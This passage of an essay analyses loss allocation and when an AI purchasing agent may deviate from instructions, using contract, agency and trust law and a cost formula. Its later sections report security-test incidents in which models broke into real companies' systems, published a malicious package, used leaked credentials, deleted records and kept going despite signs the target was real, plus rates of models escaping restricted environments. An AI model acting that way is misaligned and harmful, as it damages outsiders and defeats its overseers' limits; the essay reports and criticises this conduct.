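Identifying the better risk bearer would require estimating how often agents cause losses, how large they are, how often they coincide, and what it would cost each side to prevent them. The deployer and the developer hold most of the logs of what agents did. Trout and colleagues warn that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's settings caused a failure, which makes an insurance exclusion for model failures hard to apply. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to turn such records into prices by linking an agent's observed behavior and its setting to the losses an insurance contract would cover.

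An incident rate also requires a count of the orders that went well, which only the deployer or developer is likely to have. Trout and colleagues combined the available public data and found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They caution that the data is noisy and mixes very different kinds of harm, so an insurer could not use it to price the risk of a purchase. They also think that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive.

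A provider could estimate the correlation from its own history, but only for some kinds of loss. With 10,000 orders a year, separate fires would cause about ten losses in a typical year, while the hidden fault would cause either about twenty or none. Ten years of records would probably not include the faulty update, since a provider has a 90 percent chance of going that long without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a provider can safely carry the risk.

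The importer knows the most about how large the losses are, and it has a reason to exaggerate them if someone else is paying. Insurers learn the cost of the losses they pay for, but those that compete on private data are reluctant to share it, and public incident databases rarely include dollar amounts.

Insurers have shared claims data before. American malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists pooled their closed claims to find out what was going wrong, and insurers gave premium discounts of 15 to 25 percent to those who adopted the resulting safety practices. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although other improvements in medicine probably contributed.

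Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents, data from developers on how much their customers use AI, and a legal duty to disclose severe incidents. A $12,000 purchase would probably be too small to count as severe. The loss may also be missing from claims data, because an importer that has no insurance for it and has accepted a $1,200 limit on the provider's liability has little reason to report it.

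## What the allocation of loss implies for deviating from an instruction

Even if an insurance policy paid the importer's extra $12,000, somebody would still have to decide what the agent does on the morning of the fire. The law mostly treats that decision separately from the question of who bears the loss. Applying legal rules to an AI agent is an inference, as are the calculations below.

### An excuse is only permission to stop

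When a court excuses a seller, the seller may stop performing and owes no damages, but it gains no right to deliver something else and charge the buyer for it. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* compares excuse to an implied option to refuse to perform. The holder of such an option can choose only whether to perform, so the option does not cover buying other goods from another seller.

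The UCC divides the roles in the same way. A seller that relies on section 2-615 to excuse late delivery or non-delivery must promptly notify the buyer. Section 2-616 lets the buyer decide whether to end the affected part of the contract or accept the share the seller can still supply. Force majeure clauses commonly require notice too, as O'Keefe points out.

Section 2-614 makes a narrow exception. If the agreed type of carrier or manner of delivery becomes unavailable through nobody's fault, the seller must offer a commercially reasonable substitute and the buyer must accept it. A seller whose usual trucking firm is on strike can therefore send the goods by rail. The section covers how the goods travel, though, and gives no right to replace the goods or raise the price.

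Paying for a loss doesn't entitle a party to choose the response either. A provider that promised the named supplier's goods and agreed to cover any extra cost couldn't make the importer accept another maker's units. If it had promised 500 equivalent units from any source, it could choose the new seller without asking, because its promise left the source open and not because it was paying.

### When someone acting for another may depart from the terms

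Agency law does sometimes authorize a different performance. Section 47 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency covers unforeseen situations that the agent's instructions don't address. If the agent cannot practicably reach the principal, it may do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in its charge, unless the two have agreed otherwise. The Restatement (Third) has no separate section on emergencies and covers them under actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

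Courts have enforced the condition about reaching the principal. In *Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921), an English railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London when bad weather delayed the ship and a strike delayed the unloading. Some of the tomatoes had started to rot, so the company sold the load locally without asking the owner. The court held the company liable because it could have contacted the owner when the ship arrived. Selling may have been sensible, but the company had no authority to sell while it could still ask the owner.

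An importer with a mobile phone is much easier to reach than the owner of the tomatoes was in 1921, so emergency authority would seldom help an AI agent. It would not clearly cover the warehouse fire either, because the instruction already sets a price limit of $40,000. It would better suit an agent that has already bought frozen goods for the importer. If the power fails at the cold store at three in the morning and the importer doesn't answer, the agent could reasonably spend $300 to move the goods to another store.

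The duty to inform applies much more widely. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third), an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, the principal would want or that are material to its task. The importer would want to know about the fire, so an agent that spent two days resending the order, as in the earlier example, would fail this duty even if every purchase it made was within its authority. Reporting the fire takes little effort, and the importer needs the news whoever eventually pays.

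In trust law, the principal may be impossible to consult. A trustee manages property on terms set by another person, the settlor, who may have died decades before circumstances change. Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, allows a court to modify a trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, a change would further the trust's purposes. The court must follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. It can also change administrative terms that have become impracticable or wasteful.

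In 1931, a New York court let Joseph Pulitzer's trustees sell their shares in the company that published his newspaper, the *World*, although his will forbade it. The paper was losing a great deal of money, and the court thought Pulitzer would have cared more about providing for his family than about keeping the shares. The trustees asked the court first rather than acting on their own guess about his wishes. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts lets a trustee deviate without asking a court in an emergency, but only if there is no opportunity to ask.

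These rules differ mainly in who can give permission to deviate. A living principal can give it, and a court can stand in for a dead settlor. The person doing the work may act alone only when neither can answer in time. None of the rules depends on who could have insured the loss more cheaply, so even if the provider is the superior risk bearer, it doesn't follow that its agent may buy from somebody else.

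### Acting or asking

The superior risk bearer theory is more useful for deciding when a principal ought to grant such permission, because that question is also about comparing expected costs. Let q be the chance that the principal would approve a deviation, H the harm if the agent deviates and the principal would not have approved, and D the cost of waiting for an answer. An agent that acts at once causes an expected harm of (1 − q)H. An agent that asks first costs the principal D but avoids the harm, assuming that the principal gives the right answer. Acting unasked is better only if:

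D > (1 − q)H

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the importer would want the substitute goods at $52,000. Otherwise the goods are worth only $40,000 to it, so an unwanted purchase would cost it $12,000. The expected harm from buying without asking is 10 percent of $12,000, so the agent should go ahead only if waiting would cost more than $1,200. If delay costs nothing when the importer doesn't want the goods, the left side becomes qD and the threshold rises to about $1,333.

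The answer can change within hours. In the earlier example, the price of substitutes rose from $46,000 on the morning of the fire to $52,000 two days later, or about $125 an hour. An unwanted purchase at $46,000 would cost the importer $6,000, so the expected harm of buying immediately is $600. If the importer can answer within an hour, waiting costs $125 and the agent should ask. If the importer is asleep and won't answer for eight hours, waiting costs $1,000 and buying immediately looks better.

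The agent may have a third choice. If a seller would hold the goods overnight for a $200 fee, the agent could reserve them and let the importer decide in the morning, which costs less than either waiting or buying. An inexpensive, reversible step like this reduces the cost of delay and leaves the final decision to the importer, so it is often worth looking for one before comparing D with (1 − q)H.

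The least reliable number in the calculation is usually q, because the agent has to estimate it, and the models in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment were much worse at guessing unusual terms than normal ones. If q is really 0.6, waiting must cost more than $4,800 to justify acting unasked. An agent that mistakenly thinks q is 0.9 would act even if waiting cost only $1,300, causing expected harm $3,500 greater than the cost it avoided. The agent may not be able to tell which kind of importer it is working for.

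That uncertainty is one reason for an importer to set a limit. If the agent spends more than $40,000 whenever its estimate favors doing so, the limit no longer protects the importer from bad estimates. An explicit limit is therefore more than evidence about q. It seems best to let the agent use the calculation for choices that the instruction leaves open, such as which of two equally priced sellers to use, and let the importer decide whether to raise the limit. This is costly on the night when nobody answers and the price is climbing, but the importer can reduce that cost by giving the agent more authority beforehand.

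### When the provider bears only part of the cost

The provider decides how readily its agent asks, and it may not bear the same costs as the importer. Suppose it bears a share s of the harm from unwanted purchases and a share t of the gains and waiting costs. Acting unasked then costs the provider s(1 − q)H on average, and waiting costs it tD. It will want the agent to act unasked when tD is greater than s(1 − q)H, or equivalently when:

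D > (s/t)(1 − q)H

This matches the right threshold only if s equals t. The table uses the same q of 0.9 and H of $12,000, which make the right threshold $1,200.

| Provider's share of harm (s) | Provider's share of gains and waiting costs (t) | Agent acts unasked if waiting costs more than |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% | $12,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $1,200 |
| 10% | 50% | $240 |

If the law made the provider pay for every bad purchase but for few missed ones, the provider would fall in the first row and its agent would be too rigid. The agent would wait even if waiting cost the importer $5,000 and avoided an expected harm of only $1,200. Competition for customers can reduce this error by raising t.

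The last row describes a provider that earns a commission on each completed purchase but has capped its liability at $1,200, a tenth of the harm. If waiting cost $300, its agent would overreach by buying without asking, which would expose the importer to an expected harm of $1,200. The provider would not bear most of that harm. The judgment-proof problem has the same effect on an AI agent that has to pay from a small fund of its own.

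Equal shares give the provider the right threshold, but if the shares are small, it has little reason to pay for a system that can reach the importer at night or estimate q well. If the provider bore 1 percent of both losses, a mistake that cost the importer $3,800 would cost the provider only $38.

If the provider instead bore both losses in full, the importer would have no reason to answer its phone, because the provider would pay for the delay. A contract could fix this by making the provider pay only for the time a prompt importer would need to answer.

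### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both address instructions that no longer fit the situation. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution. According to Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, the company chose an 84-page document meant to instill good judgment over a list of hard-coded rules because judgment can adapt to situations that rules may not anticipate.

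Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes seriously the delay that waiting for a person can cause in long autonomous tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to put a question to a person without halting all its work, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also states that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. When a task hits an obstacle, Claude should be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal or that a restriction does not apply, and it may simply report that it cannot do the task as specified. This is close to the calculation above, where reserving the goods is an example of a reversible choice.

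OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), already told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised version on October 29, 2026, saying that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

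Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes passages that bear on the importer's case. The revised spec criticizes a model that follows instructions only literally, because it fails users in the cases they did not foresee. It also criticizes a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. The model may point out what the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made, so on this view even a q of 0.99 does not count as approval.

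After the warehouse fire, the agent would tell the importer and keep the $40,000 limit under both documents. Anthropic's guidance on long tasks gives the agent more freedom to keep working while a question is pending, while OpenAI's puts more emphasis on the difference between predicting consent and having it. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's reliance on character, and thinks the latest revision may have widened it.

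Under the revised Model Spec, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real even if someone has described the task as a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd to mention only side effects, because the direct effects may be real too. The exception is also weak because an explicit instruction to treat the effects as unreal can be wrong. The revision now lets users override the principle that models should control and communicate side effects.

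These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models sometimes behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (website version) also says that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals.

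### How often agents ask or stop

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) gave agents programming tasks with important details removed. The agents often failed to notice that the instructions were incomplete and that they needed to ask. When they did ask a simulated user questions, their performance improved by as much as 74 percent over agents that could not ask.

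*QuestBench* (2025) tested whether models could choose the right question to ask when a problem lacked one fact. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. Some could solve the complete version of a problem but not identify what was missing from the incomplete one. Similarly, a purchasing agent might know how to buy goods but not recognize that it needs to ask whether the importer is willing to pay more.

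Later models may well be better at this. Anthropic reported a related improvement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The paper includes tests on ordinary software and data tasks that models could not finish without probing or breaking out of their restricted environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 59 percent. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

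These results concern a particular kind of overreach. A model that never crosses a boundary might still buy a poor substitute or ask forty unnecessary questions a day. None of the three studies accounted for the harm from delay, so they can't show whether agents ask at the right threshold. An experiment could test this by varying the harm from delay and from a wrong guess, then recording when the agent goes ahead.

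### When the premise of an instruction is false

Anthropic's assessment mainly covers four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The incidents involved seven runs and four models. The prompts described a fictional target and a setup with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach companies unrelated to the exercise.

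In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. The prompts did not list which systems the models were allowed to attack, so the instructions had a gap as well as a false premise.

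The humans could have prevented all this most easily. Anthropic said the environment behind the first three incidents it found belonged to Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration inside that company's environment. But Anthropic chose to run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, and could have checked the connection itself. According to TechSpot, Anthropic said the incidents reflected a "failure of operational security". Anthropic believes none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running models in this way.

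Under the superior risk bearer theory, Irregular and Anthropic were both far better placed to prevent the loss than the companies whose systems the models entered. It is less clear which of the two was better placed. That depends on what each had agreed to check, and on whether one test of the connection by either would have been enough. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating.

Another party's earlier error does not make the models' behavior acceptable. A security guard sent on a drill can fairly rely on the employer's word that the burglars are actors until there is good reason to doubt it. The models had permission to attack simulated systems. Once the systems turned out to be real, the models had no permission, just as a seller whose warehouse has burned down has no permission to ship different goods.

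Stopping would also have been cheap. Suppose a target had only a 5 percent chance of being real, a break-in would do $100,000 of damage if it was, and repeating the exercise the next day would cost $500. The expected harm of going ahead would be $5,000, ten times the cost of stopping. When Anthropic later paused a copy of the record and asked Mythos 5 for the chance that its target was real, it answered 5 percent. When it was pressed on why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 2 percent or less.

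Anthropic found other signs that the models' reasoning favored carrying on. When Mythos 5 saw the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the task history, it judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, it clearly drew that conclusion about 1 percent of the time. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but later said it should not have made such a strong claim based on the models' own statements. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence.

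A purchasing agent that is keen to complete an order may overestimate q, the chance that the importer would approve, and become more certain as it puts more work into the order. The act-or-ask calculation gives little protection if the agent adjusts its estimates until they support what it was already doing.

A clear, well-timed statement did help. When Anthropic reran part of the task and told Mythos 5 unambiguously that a system was on the real internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It stopped at once 90 percent of the time when a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch was the last thing it read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. This is a good reason to enforce an importer's spending limit through the payment account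 as well as in the instruction, because the account applies the limit equally at every step.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that the behavior it most wants is for a model to recognize a real target and stop unprompted. An internal research model did this in one incident, but it continued its attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

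The newer models overreached less in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also did harm only after saying that they were in a simulation, which was true.

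### Harm to people outside the contract

Posner and Rosenfield's theory is little help to the companies whose systems the models entered, because it is about how the two parties to a contract would have divided a risk between themselves, and these companies were not parties to one. Anthropic and Irregular could agree that one of them will pay for any accident, and adjust the price of the tests accordingly. Their agreement would not reduce the damage to anyone else, and if neither expected to compensate outsiders, both might find it cheaper to skip the check. Calabresi's version of the argument suits this case better, because he developed it for accidents between strangers.

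The act-or-ask calculation must also include X, the expected harm to outsiders if the agent acts. Acting unasked could be better only if D is greater than (1 − q)H + X. Raising q to 1 eliminates (1 − q)H but not X, because a principal cannot consent on behalf of a stranger. For the same reason, X remains if the agent asks and the principal says yes. For something like a break-in, the agent cannot lawfully make this trade-off at all, even if delay would be very expensive.

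Under the law of excuse, a risk to other people can justify a party in refusing to perform. O'Keefe reproduces an example from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts in which a shipowner has agreed to carry goods to a foreign port. A civil war breaks out, and the rebels threaten to sink every ship bound for the port. The owner may refuse to send the ship, even though the owner never agreed to sail on it, because the risk of injury to others is enough to make performance impracticable. A model that discovers it is attacking a real company has at least as good a reason to stop.

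### Deciding in advance who will decide

If neither the contract nor the law of excuse determines who may choose a different performance, the parties can specify this themselves. O'Keefe proposes this for agreements made before advanced AI arrives that are supposed to work afterwards. He suggests that the parties agree to be bound by certain decisions made later, with better information, and set standards in advance to limit those decisions. He calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission".

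He regards the superior risk bearer theory as an unspoken version of the same idea, since the parties in effect agree in advance that a court will decide who should bear the loss. The court decides only after the damage is done, but an explicit agreement can give the decision to someone who is available when circumstances change.

His tools include options, flexible standards, duties to renegotiate, and decisions by third parties such as experts or arbitrators. Each has limits. An option only lets its holder accept or decline terms the parties have already fixed. The parties can combine it with another tool, for example by giving one side an option to reopen the contract if certain conditions are met.

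A standard can be too vague to apply. O'Keefe contrasts two American publishing cases. One court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because industry practice gave the words a meaning. Another refused to enforce a promise to use "best efforts" to agree on renewing a contract because it had nothing to measure the efforts against. An importer that tells its agent to "do whatever is reasonable" after a fire is being similarly vague. An instruction to follow the importer's purchasing rules, or to match the quality of its last three orders, gives the agent and any later judge a standard to check the agent's decision against.

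A duty to renegotiate may produce no agreement, and some tribunals have held that an obligation to negotiate does not oblige the parties to agree. O'Keefe also reports legal scholar Klaus Peter Berger's list of what such a duty usually involves, which includes supplying relevant information, answering offers promptly, and not creating established facts during the negotiations except in an emergency. The last would be a sensible rule for an agent waiting for an answer, because if it has already paid for 500 units when the importer responds, the importer has lost most of its choice.

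The importer could cover its own case with a few lines of instructions. If the supplier cannot deliver, the agent may buy equivalent units from any of four approved sellers for up to $46,000. Above that price, it must call the importer and then a named deputy. If neither answers within two hours, it may spend up to $200 on reserving goods but may not buy them. Each line leaves a decision to a person or agent who will know more by then than the importer does today, and limits what they can do.

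An instruction like this would also make it much easier to decide who pays, because agency law already puts the cost of authorized purchases on the principal. The importer would bear the extra $6,000 if the agent bought at $46,000, but would have a strong claim against the provider if the agent spent $52,000 without calling anyone. Inferring who bears the loss from what the agent was authorized to do is therefore a stronger argument than the reverse. This argument works only if the provider's product lets the importer approve other sellers and name a deputy.
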